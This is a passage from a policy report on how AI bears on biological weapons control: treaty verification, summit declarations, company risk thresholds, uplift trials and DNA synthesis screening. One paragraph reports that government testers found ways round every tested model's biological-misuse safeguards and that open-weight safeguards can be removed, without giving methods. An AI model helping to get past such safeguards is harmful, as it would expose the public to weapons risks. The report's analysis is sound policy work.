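Catching every breach would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Better data would help mainly by explaining unusual but innocent activity, for example by showing that a large order of growth medium went to a new vaccine factory. Even then, false alarms would have to fall a hundredfold before half the alarms were real.

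The last row assumes that visiting inspectors recognise four out of five breaches and wrongly suspect 2% of innocent laboratories. Visits improve the odds a great deal, but about 505 would be needed. The organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban inspected only about 240 industrial sites a year before the pandemic. The calculation also assumes that the inspectors learn something new. If the software flags a laboratory because of its large fermenters and the inspectors suspect it for the same reason, the visit adds little.

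NTI, apparently in reply to Trump's speech, recommended assessments modelled on the Joint External Evaluations, in which a country invites foreign experts to visit and judge how well it could handle an outbreak. Such visits could clear up many false alarms. A government with something to hide could decline them, though its refusal might itself be informative.

The same figures suggest that a detector could help inspectors choose which laboratories to visit. A random selection of 505 laboratories would include an average of 0.25 violators, while the same number chosen by following the alarms would include nearly five. A detector far too unreliable to support an accusation could therefore make an inspectorate about 19 times more efficient at finding violators, but no such inspectorate exists.

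In practice, nobody knows the error rates assumed above. To measure how many breaches a detector catches, its developers need known breaches to test it on, and only a handful of secret state programmes have come to light since 1975. Governments could stage violations, with some laboratories acting as violators, but that would test the software on what its designers imagine cheating looks like.

### Whether software can judge intent

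The BWC bans work based on its purpose, so even a perfect description of a laboratory may not show whether it is breaking the ban. Fluegel reports that some specialists increasingly think dual use may make true verification impossible. He found both scepticism and enthusiasm about AI among experts, but nobody who expected it to fill the gap by itself. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the treaty gap* (2025) says that a modern weapon may be more a "workflow of data and design tools" and experiments spread across several countries than an object, and each part of that workflow could have an innocent explanation.

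A state's intent can arguably be inferred from its actions, as courts infer people's intent from what they bought, hid and lied about. A state that wants a biological weapon has to make enough of the agent, keep it stable and find a way to spread it, and these steps can leave records that medical research would not. Software that links a freeze-dryer in one city to aerosol tests in another might find a pattern that human analysts had no time to look for.

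However, defensive programmes produce many of the same patterns as offensive ones. Any competent detector should have flagged the germ factory that the United States secretly built before 2001. Whether that would have been a false alarm depends on whether one believes the project was defensive, and more data about the factory would not have settled that. Governments could have used software to recognise that the factory needed explaining, and the convention already lets them ask for an explanation. AI would therefore probably be most useful for helping governments prepare well-documented questions for the accused government to answer.

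### Who would trust it

Trump promised a system that "everyone" could trust, but CBW Events raised two doubts about that. Classified information might leak if governments used it to train a shared system. Governments also might not believe the system's output, since it is usually impossible to see how an AI system reached its output.

A government accused by an American system would also want to know who set the threshold for an alarm, whether American biodefence laboratories faced the same threshold, and where its own data went. The concern about data has a precedent, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Fluegel suggests that Trump might stay interested if the project became a way to export American AI to poorer countries, which could use it for biomedical research and for their declarations.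 That could well appeal to the White House, but it would make the system harder for China and Russia to accept.

Publishing the software would answer some of these objections but make the system easier to fool. A state with a secret programme could run its own records through the detector and alter them until they no longer set off an alarm.

Governments could avoid relying on a single trusted system by sharing the data and each analysing it with their own software. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests does something similar. It sends its seismic and other measurements to all its member states, which decide for themselves whether an explosion was nuclear. If American, Chinese and Indian models all flagged the same laboratory, its government would find the result hard to dismiss. If they disagreed, diplomats could at least argue about particular invoices and papers. But seismic stations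 record an explosion whether or not the country responsible cooperates, while most of the useful records about a laboratory belong to its owner or its government.

Governments would also need to keep trusting an AI verification system as it was updated. At the December 2025 side event, an adviser from the US Department of Energy pointed out that new AI tools keep replacing old ones and that someone must keep them reliable. A government that had spent a year examining one version of the system would have to examine the next version from the beginning.

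## What the AI summits have said about biological misuse

The BWC binds only states, but companies build the most capable AI models. Since 2023, international AI summits in England, South Korea, France and India have brought governments and those companies together. The summits' declarations, which are political commitments, became much more specific about biological weapons in 2024 and omitted the subject after that.

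### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park said in the Bletchley Declaration that they were "especially concerned" by the risks of the most capable AI "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The declaration does not mention weapons, so its reference to biotechnology could mean a laboratory accident as easily as an attack. It is notable mainly because both the United States and China accepted it, along with 26 other countries and the European Union.

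Six months later, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit were much more precise. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, making, obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons. The word "meaningfully" excludes a model that only repeats what is in an encyclopedia. The ministers also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the BWC and Security Council resolution 1540, and said they planned to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe.

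The Seoul sentence covers only non-state actors. A government that used AI in its own biological weapons programme would breach the BWC, but it would fall outside the danger the ministers described. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union joined the statement. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list of countries that joined at Seoul.

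The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, had a much wider agenda. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains nothing on biological weapons. It acknowledges the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits, but singles out risks to information integrity for further work. A few days before the meeting, Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft and reported that experts considered it a "wasted opportunity".

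Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the declaration from France's AI Action Summit, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain's objection was about security. A spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, the American objection was reportedly to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity.

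A year later, governments at the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". This is the closest their declaration comes to mentioning biological misuse. On security, it favours "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policies. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

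| Summit | Closest wording to biological misuse | Who joined | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Especially concerned by risks in "biotechnology" | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Russia |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Models that could help non-state actors make or use biological weapons | 27 countries and the EU | China, Russia |
| Paris, February 2025 | None | 61 countries and blocs | United States, Britain |
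| New Delhi, February 2026 | "Potential security aspects" | 89 countries and two organisations | Pakistan, North Korea |

The New Delhi total comes from IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The signatories include Russia and Iran, the two countries whose objections had been slowing the BWC talks, as well as the United States, Britain and China. The weakest text on biological weapons has the most signatories. That may be because vague texts are easier to sign, but the summit hosts also had different aims, and India's priority was to spread the benefits of AI to countries that lack it.

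Widening access to AI can conflict with keeping it away from biological weapons. The New Delhi declaration promotes open-source applications and wider access to AI for science, which would help researchers in poorer countries. But developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The declaration doesn't address this conflict, although the earlier Seoul statement gave governments a starting point by raising the question of how capable a model must be before it is too dangerous to release without safeguards.

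### The thresholds promised at Seoul

Governments and companies made separate promises about thresholds, and the governments' promise was weaker. Ministers said they would work with companies, academics and civil society "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this more strongly, as an agreement to work together on thresholds "including in building biological and chemical weapons".

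No joint thresholds appear to have followed, and neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration contains any. The deadline the ministers had set themselves passed without a result, though a government could argue that it broke no promise because it had announced only an ambition to make proposals.

Sixteen companies, from the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere, promised more by agreeing to publish safety frameworks that set out the risks they would consider intolerable. The text, recorded in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers severe risks in general and includes a commitment to keep them below thresholds defined in advance. The UK Government said that, "in the extreme", companies would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

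Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve of the twenty as having published a policy by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, notes that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The signatories without a policy included Mistral AI in France, the Technology Innovation Institute in the Emirates, and Zhipu AI and MiniMax in China. Several of these publish their models' weights and have to decide about safeguards before release, so thresholds would be especially useful to them.

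Sixty per cent is a respectable result for a voluntary promise, and the twelve companies include the developers of most of the strongest models. But each company wrote its own thresholds. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, the test is whether a model gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Under Anthropic's, it is whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make such weapons. Because OpenAI compares models with 2021 tools, a model slightly better than last year's could cross its threshold while adding little to what a novice can already get elsewhere. A company that compared the same model with today's internet and free models might conclude that it was harmless.

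Companies can also change their thresholds. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed and announce the decision publicly. A threshold that governments agreed on would reduce the pressure to do this, because it would apply to the competitor too.

Since the Seoul summit, the European Union and California have made some of what companies promised there compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act also lists such weapons among the risks that developers must assess. Both laws make it harder for a company to have no policy or to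 ignore the one it has, but companies still set their own thresholds for how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

### What the evidence shows about uplift

To set a threshold, governments would need to know how much current models help people make biological weapons. The Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to assess this and other risks. The second full edition came out in February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi meeting. It found that general-purpose models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions, and that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. The report also said that policymakers still find it hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, hold novices back.

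Part of the concern comes from written tests. In 2025 the non-profit SecureBio published 322 questions about practical problems in virology. Expert virologists, who had internet access and answered questions matched to their specialities, got 22% right. OpenAI's model o3 got 44% right. The result shows that a model can have knowledge that is scarce even among specialists, but the test did not involve anyone using that knowledge.

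Active Site, a research organisation, ran the missing laboratory test between June and August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or the internet alone on a series of tasks that together represented a demanding procedure from virus research. The investigators who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in, and Active Site had registered its plan beforehand.

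Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core procedure, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and its largest lead was 69% to 55%. None of these differences, including the one on the core procedure, was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have lowered participants' chances somewhat or more than doubled them.

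The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists over a summer. It is weak evidence about smaller effects, because so few people finished that the group with models would have needed roughly fourteen completions, against the other group's five, for the difference to be statistically significant. News coverage can easily overstate this result as "AI gives no uplift", when even a small effect could matter if enough people tried.

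On written tasks, by contrast, language models have helped novices. Researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio gave novices eight sets of security-related biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. The models often scored higher on their own, which suggests that the novices did not always use them well. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure.

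These studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. A model can correct a written plan, but it cannot easily detect that somebody's hands are unsteady or that a sample is contaminated. Lack of hands-on experience may be the main remaining obstacle for novices, though it may matter less as models get better at interpreting photographs and video of lab work and users get better at asking questions.

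The models in Active Site's trial are now well over a year old, so its result gives no reassurance about the models of late 2026. NTI's survey of AI and biology for spring 2026 describes steady but incremental progress. It found that protein design tools had kept improving and that AI agents that write software had lowered the barriers to computational biology. This affects people who already know some biology more than it affects complete beginners. Several of the experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted emphasised the risk from language models, while others emphasised the risk from specialised tools. Active Site's trial tested novices, so it could not measure how much specialised tools help skilled people.

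Specialised biological AI tools have fewer protections than general-purpose models. The International AI Safety Report cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. It also cites an assessment that rated 23% of the most capable tools as having high potential for misuse and found that most of those were fully open source. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments mainly develop general-purpose models, and many biological design tools come from universities that did not take part.

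### Safeguards that developers have switched on

The large developers acted before the trial results were available. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with additional protections, including separate programs that scan requests and answers and block those that could help with weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold, though it had not established that it had. OpenAI took the same approach in July with an agent that could browse the web and carry out tasks, and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

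This reading of a threshold is stricter than the Seoul text required, and it is sensible when testing is slow. A company that waited for a significant result from a laboratory trial would have released several newer models by the time it got one.

The effectiveness of the protections is less certain. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, about 90% of participants with access to models reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite safeguards. The AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but it also found that safeguards were improving rapidly. Its experts needed ten minutes to find a general method of extracting help with biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Most novices probably couldn't find a method that takes experts seven hours, but one person who finds it could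 publish it for others to use.

None of this protects models whose weights are public, because users can remove safeguards from their own copies. A government that wanted to act on the evidence would therefore have to decide what to ask of developers before they publish a model, a decision the Seoul ministers postponed.

### Between the civilian and the military forums

Some specialists see a gap between the forums where governments discuss AI. They say the UN's civilian bodies cannot deal with military matters and the military forums are not interested in biology. The founding texts largely support this view.

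In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to the non-military domain. The Paris summit statement similarly says that it "relates to civil applications and use of AI only", and presents this as the approach of previous summits. But the Bletchley and Seoul declarations contain no such restriction, and the Seoul ministers explicitly discussed weapons.

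In the American Political Declaration and the REAIM documents on military AI, the only passage relevant to biological misuse is a general one on weapons of mass destruction in the 2024 Blueprint. Governments at the Paris summit also considered a separate statement on military AI, but *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* describes it as dealing with fully autonomous systems and human oversight in warfare.

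The UN panel's non-military mandate still allows it to study some weapons risks. A terrorist who asks a chatbot for help is not a military user, so the panel could study that case, and the Seoul sentence covers it directly. The remaining gap is a state laboratory that uses AI to develop a biological weapon. The UN panel would have to treat that work as military and therefore outside its mandate, the Seoul sentence is limited to non-state actors, and the military forums have not covered biology.

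State programmes are an important case to leave out because their laboratories employ skilled people, who have the most to gain from biological design tools. The Soviet programme showed what a government can do with such people in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) applies to these laboratories, but its parties have discussed AI mainly outside their formal meetings. In February 2026, for example, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the convention's support unit held an online briefing, *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), on how general-purpose models are changing biological research. The experts whom the parties may appoint from 2027 could study both state and non-state uses of AI, provided no government blocks the work.

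### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a new international text. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
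- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself without human direction. Biological weapons do not appear in the announcement, and the fourth guardrail is too general for a company to work out from it what to do about them. The plan is currently vaguer on this subject than what Britain and 26 other countries accepted in Seoul.

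The third guardrail could matter more, because companies currently decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, mostly based on their own tests. If independent experts could check that judgement, governments would not have to take it on trust. Burnham also said that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The institute already tests models for biological misuse, so its standards may be more specific than the political text.

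The G20 is a reasonable place to seek an international agreement on AI regulation because it includes the United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union, and is much smaller than the UN. But it works by consensus, and President Trump had told Asian and Pacific leaders less than two weeks earlier that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. If the G20 talks stall, British companies could have neither an international agreement nor a British AI law to follow.

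### Whether an agreement on AI and biological weapons is realistic

American researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria, and the news prompted calls for international rules. Soon afterward, in August 2026, James Lewis argued against an agreement in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026). He considered the calls disconnected from reality, and later argued at Brookings that arms control does not suit AI.

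Lewis thinks an agreement needs three things. Governments must see the danger in the same way, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They must all want to deal with it, and he sees no sign that China or Russia is willing to discuss it seriously with the United States. And few governments should take part, because each additional participant makes agreement harder. He would therefore keep the talks away from the UN and would not let companies join as equals. He also warns that China might use negotiations to slow American progress, because in past talks on conventional weapons it proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

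Lewis recalls that early negotiators considered restrictions on breweries, because their equipment can also grow bacteria for weapons. He also argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and can infect the attacker, and that AI doesn't change this.

Lewis is weaker on history than on diplomacy. He writes that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. That leaves out the anthrax letters of 2001 and Japan's use of plague and other diseases against Chinese civilians during the Second World War. The Tokyo subway attack of 1995 used nerve gas, a chemical weapon. He also cites the American bombing of a medicine factory in Sudan in 1998 as a mistake about biological weapons, but the United States had suspected a nerve agent there, which is also a chemical weapon. These cases show that some people have been willing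 to try such weapons, and the fear of infecting oneself deters a terrorist less than it deters an army, but the cases don't refute his claim that the weapons are hard to use.

The BWC is a counterexample to Lewis's first condition. Governments negotiated it between 1969 and 1972, after President Richard Nixon had given up the American biological weapons programme, without a biological crisis comparable to the Cuban missile crisis. Lewis could reply that the Soviet Union signed and then cheated on an enormous scale, as one would expect from an agreement without a shared sense of danger.

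Supporters of a US-China agreement usually propose a narrow one. In *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio*, Heslop and Keep proposed that Washington and Beijing begin with AI that could help terrorists build chemical or biological weapons, because neither government wants terrorists to have them. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith makes the same argument about models with public weights. Such an agreement would not require either country to give up a weapon, count its forces or pause its AI development, so it would avoid much of what made arms control difficult.

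States also share more common ground than Lewis allows. China joined the Bletchley Declaration, and in September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework warning that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. That warning is close to the sentence China had declined to endorse in Seoul four months earlier. Resolution 1540 is a precedent for acting on a shared interest of this kind. The fifteen members of the Security Council adopted it unanimously, so it bound every UN member without a negotiation among nearly 200 governments.

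The strongest objection to the narrower proposal is political. CNAS argued in May 2026 that distrust over the origins of COVID-19 complicates any American–Chinese discussion of AI misuse, and that military AI is an easier subject to make progress on. Commercial interests are also an obstacle, because Chinese companies compete largely by publishing their models' weights and would suspect that an American proposal to restrict dangerous open models was meant to hurt them. That suspicion would be reasonable if the proposed rule were based on a model's size or origin. A rule based on a shared biological test would be easier to defend, and any government could download a published model and run the test itself.

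Lewis instead proposes asking what existing agreements such as the BWC need in order to cover AI. One advantage is that almost every state has already accepted the BWC's ban. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) wanted governments to do this and also create new mechanisms, because it considered the existing ones outdated and underfunded. But the BWC's parties have struggled for years to agree even on a committee of scientists, and Russia has been one of the main objectors. Adding to the convention would require cooperation from the same governments that Lewis considers unwilling to negotiate something new.

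## Screening orders for synthetic DNA as a test of follow-through

A government can regulate companies that sell DNA on its territory without waiting for other governments to agree. Its rules for these companies are therefore good evidence of how seriously it takes its own statements about AI and biological weapons.

Before a virus or toxin designed with AI can hurt anyone, somebody has to make its genetic material, and most laboratories order synthetic DNA from a company. For this reason, RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* calls synthesis screening "a critical point of control".

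In screening, software compares the requested sequence with sequences linked to dangerous organisms and toxins, and the company checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. If something looks wrong, the company can ask questions, refuse the order or report it, all without knowing whether the customer used AI.

### The industry's own standards

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) explains that such a segment is generally harmless by itself, but the purchase drew attention to how little the sellers checked. In 2009 five large manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and wrote a Harmonized Screening Protocol for its members. The US government issued its first guidance, which was also voluntary, a year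 later. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the American system as the product of "reactive steps" by government and industry.

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20688-2 in 2024. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first globally negotiated standard with requirements for screening, but no country has to adopt it. Smaller companies can get help from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Geneva, which offers open-source screening software called the Common Mechanism, runs a consortium on screening standards and maintains a map of the world's DNA suppliers. Experts from four continents helped develop the software, and IBBIS hosts it in Switzerland so that it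 does not look like one country's system.

Estimates of how much of the market screens orders vary widely. NTI estimated, while the Common Mechanism was still in development, that the consortium's members had about 80% of the global market, so roughly one order in five probably went unscreened. Zakaria and colleagues, using the IBBIS map, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, about a tenth, have publicly identifiable screening. Both figures could be right, because a few large companies sell most of the DNA. They are also rough, since some companies outside the consortium may screen, and others may screen without advertising it.

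For security, the share of companies is probably the more important figure, because a customer who wants to avoid screening can choose where to order. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* argues that roughly 80% of suppliers must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully, and that this can work as long as outsiders cannot tell which suppliers do not screen. That condition is hard to meet if governments want laboratories to buy only from approved suppliers, because they must then tell the laboratories which suppliers those are.

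A company's statement that it screens orders is also weak evidence that its screening works. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which a fictitious organisation without a laboratory ordered material that should have raised concern. Thirty-six of the 38 suppliers shipped it, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. Some may have followed the protocol correctly, in which case the protocol was too weak.

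### What governments require

| Rule | Legal force in late 2026 | Whom it covers | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework, April 2024 | Condition of federal funding, now replaced | Federally funded buyers and, through them, their suppliers | Suppliers vouched for themselves |
| US policy, November 2026 | Condition of federal funding, in full force from October 2027 | The same | A federal agency tests suppliers and screening software |
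| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Would be binding; not enacted | Everyone who sells synthetic DNA or the machines that make it | The Commerce Department, with penalties |
| UK guidance, October 2024 | Voluntary | Suppliers, users and makers of the machines | Nobody |
| EU Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | Would be binding; adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | National authorities, through audits and fines |
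| China | No national screening rule | Some large companies, as consortium members | Companies vouch for themselves |

The Biden administration's framework did not need a new law because it worked through federal funding. Federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. To qualify, a supplier could post a statement of compliance on its website or give one to the customer and the funding agency (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Manufacturers*, 2024).

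President Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework in January 2025. The framework's first stage was due to take effect on 26 April, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Nine days later, Trump signed a new order that gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* noted that the deadline passed on 3 August 2025 without new guidance, which left it unclear what standards applied.

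The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late and after the date for the old framework's stricter second stage had also passed. But the new policy is considerably stronger. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, federally funded life scientists must buy from certified suppliers, which have to use approved screening software, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test both the software and the suppliers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have a reason to supervise their laboratories.

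How well this works will depend on NIST, whose duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

The policy also covers less than Trump's order called for. The order was meant to extend screening to research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. The policy only encourages suppliers to screen orders placed without federal funding. The share of DNA purchases it does not cover may be larger than 25%, because pharmaceutical companies are among the main buyers.

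A supplier that sells only to private customers therefore still has little reason to screen. Companies that skip screening save money and gain an advantage over those that do it (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). This helps explain why large American suppliers have asked for a law that covers everyone. They already pay for screening, and a law would make their competitors pay too. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that such rules could also entrench the largest companies, which can most easily afford to comply.

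Two bills in Congress would close the gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026, and the House has a similar bill, H.R. 10197. According to ARI (2026), an advocacy group, the Senate bill would give the Commerce Department a year to issue binding rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA or the equipment to make it. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and is aiming for early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

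State legislators in California and New York have proposed their own screening laws. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argues that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to administer and easy to evade.

Mehta and Hopkins list 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018, and see the increase as a sign of momentum. But their list includes letters, reports and bills that never passed, so their evidence suggests that the US government has discussed screening far more than it has required it.

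### Britain, Europe and China

Britain published its screening guidance five months after joining the Seoul summit's statement on AI and biological weapons. The guidance sets out how suppliers should check orders and customers and when they should escalate a concern, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty. The guidance also lacks the funding condition that gave the American framework some force.

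The European Commission's proposal is the most ambitious of the government plans. The text, published by the Council of the EU, cites "divergent or absent national rules" on products such as the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens to justify common rules. Suppliers would have to report suspicious transactions. National authorities would audit suppliers, focusing on those that pose the greatest risk, and could fine them up to 5% of their annual global revenue. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, an advisory group would also monitor new risks, including those from AI models used in biology.

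None of this is law yet. In June, EU ministers agreed on an accompanying directive on modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026), but the screening rules are in a separate regulation. The same day, ministers were still divided over another part of the package, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026). A dispute about the price of medicines could therefore delay the screening rules. In New Zealand, a bill that would make screening compulsory has similarly stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

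Neither China nor India has a national policy on screening. But two of China's major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the industry consortium and state that they screen. Zhang (2025), in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, put the Chinese market at 0.9 billion yuan in 2023, about an eighth of the 7.16 billion worldwide. The Chinese scientists Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025) argue in *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening* that regulators who rely on fixed lists of organisms will struggle with new genes and microbes that are hard to classify. They see screening as a way to supplement those lists and perhaps gradually replace them.

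American rules have some influence on Chinese suppliers, because foreign companies must follow them to sell to federally funded American customers. Cooperation between the two governments is harder. Mehta and Hopkins warn that distrust can stop the governments from sharing information about suspicious customers, so a company in one country may not learn that a company in the other has already refused the same customer.

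### What a rule on firms makes checkable

An inspector can check whether a DNA supplier follows a screening rule by examining its records, testing its software or placing a trial order to see whether the company questions it. A promise that AI will not help anyone make biological weapons leaves the inspector with nothing comparable to examine. None of these checks requires judging anyone's intentions, the task that makes the BWC so hard to verify. Outsiders can do some of them too, as the *Guardian* reporter did in 2006. Even without any right to send inspectors, a government could learn a good deal about screening in another country by commissioning trial orders there.

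However, such checks can establish only whether companies are making it harder for private individuals and terrorist groups to get dangerous DNA, which is narrower than the promise. A government with a secret weapons programme could make its own DNA or order a domestic supplier to cooperate, and its screening system could still pass every test. The checks also do not show whether AI companies have kept their models from giving dangerous advice.

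Screening is therefore mainly evidence of whether states are meeting their duty under the BWC to prevent violations on their territory. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that this duty already covers synthetic DNA and that states should adopt screening to fulfil it. If that is right, most of the convention's parties fall far short of this duty. Britain's decision to keep its guidance voluntary suggests that its government does not think the convention requires a screening law.

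AI-designed sequences have exposed weaknesses in screening software, and major suppliers have updated their systems in response. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, accept that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, although their organisation, Sentinel Bio, funds work to promote screening. A one-time certificate would soon be out of date, so NIST will have to keep repeating its tests.

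A more basic gap is that a customer refused by one company can try another in a country without rules. Researchers in 15 African countries told IBBIS that their suppliers did little or no screening. Zakaria and colleagues attribute this mostly to a lack of regulation and money, not to opposition. They suggest that such countries start with basic checks, because demanding the most advanced methods at once could deter suppliers from screening at all.

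Mehta and Hopkins are more optimistic that the American market can spread screening without a treaty. American buyers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep selling to them. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. This is an argument for a law covering the whole American market. The November policy covers only federally funded buyers, and even suppliers that serve them do not have to screen their other customers.

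Benchtop synthesisers make DNA inside the user's own laboratory, so no outside company has to see the order. The November policy requires new machines sold to federally funded laboratories to block any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The EU's proposal would also require built-in screening. A regulator can test a machine before it goes on sale, but finding out what happens to it afterwards is much harder.

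The American policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. It encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines or offer trade-ins but does not require it, a weakness that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out to *Science*. Monrad and colleagues consider securing benchtop machines essential to their goals for 2030, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on it full-time.

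## Why compliance is hard to check: the cases compared

A US federal agency will soon test whether DNA suppliers screen their orders. None of the international promises about AI and nuclear or biological weapons includes a comparable test.

| Case | Binding? | Major powers | Key term left undefined | Means of checking | Follow-up so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
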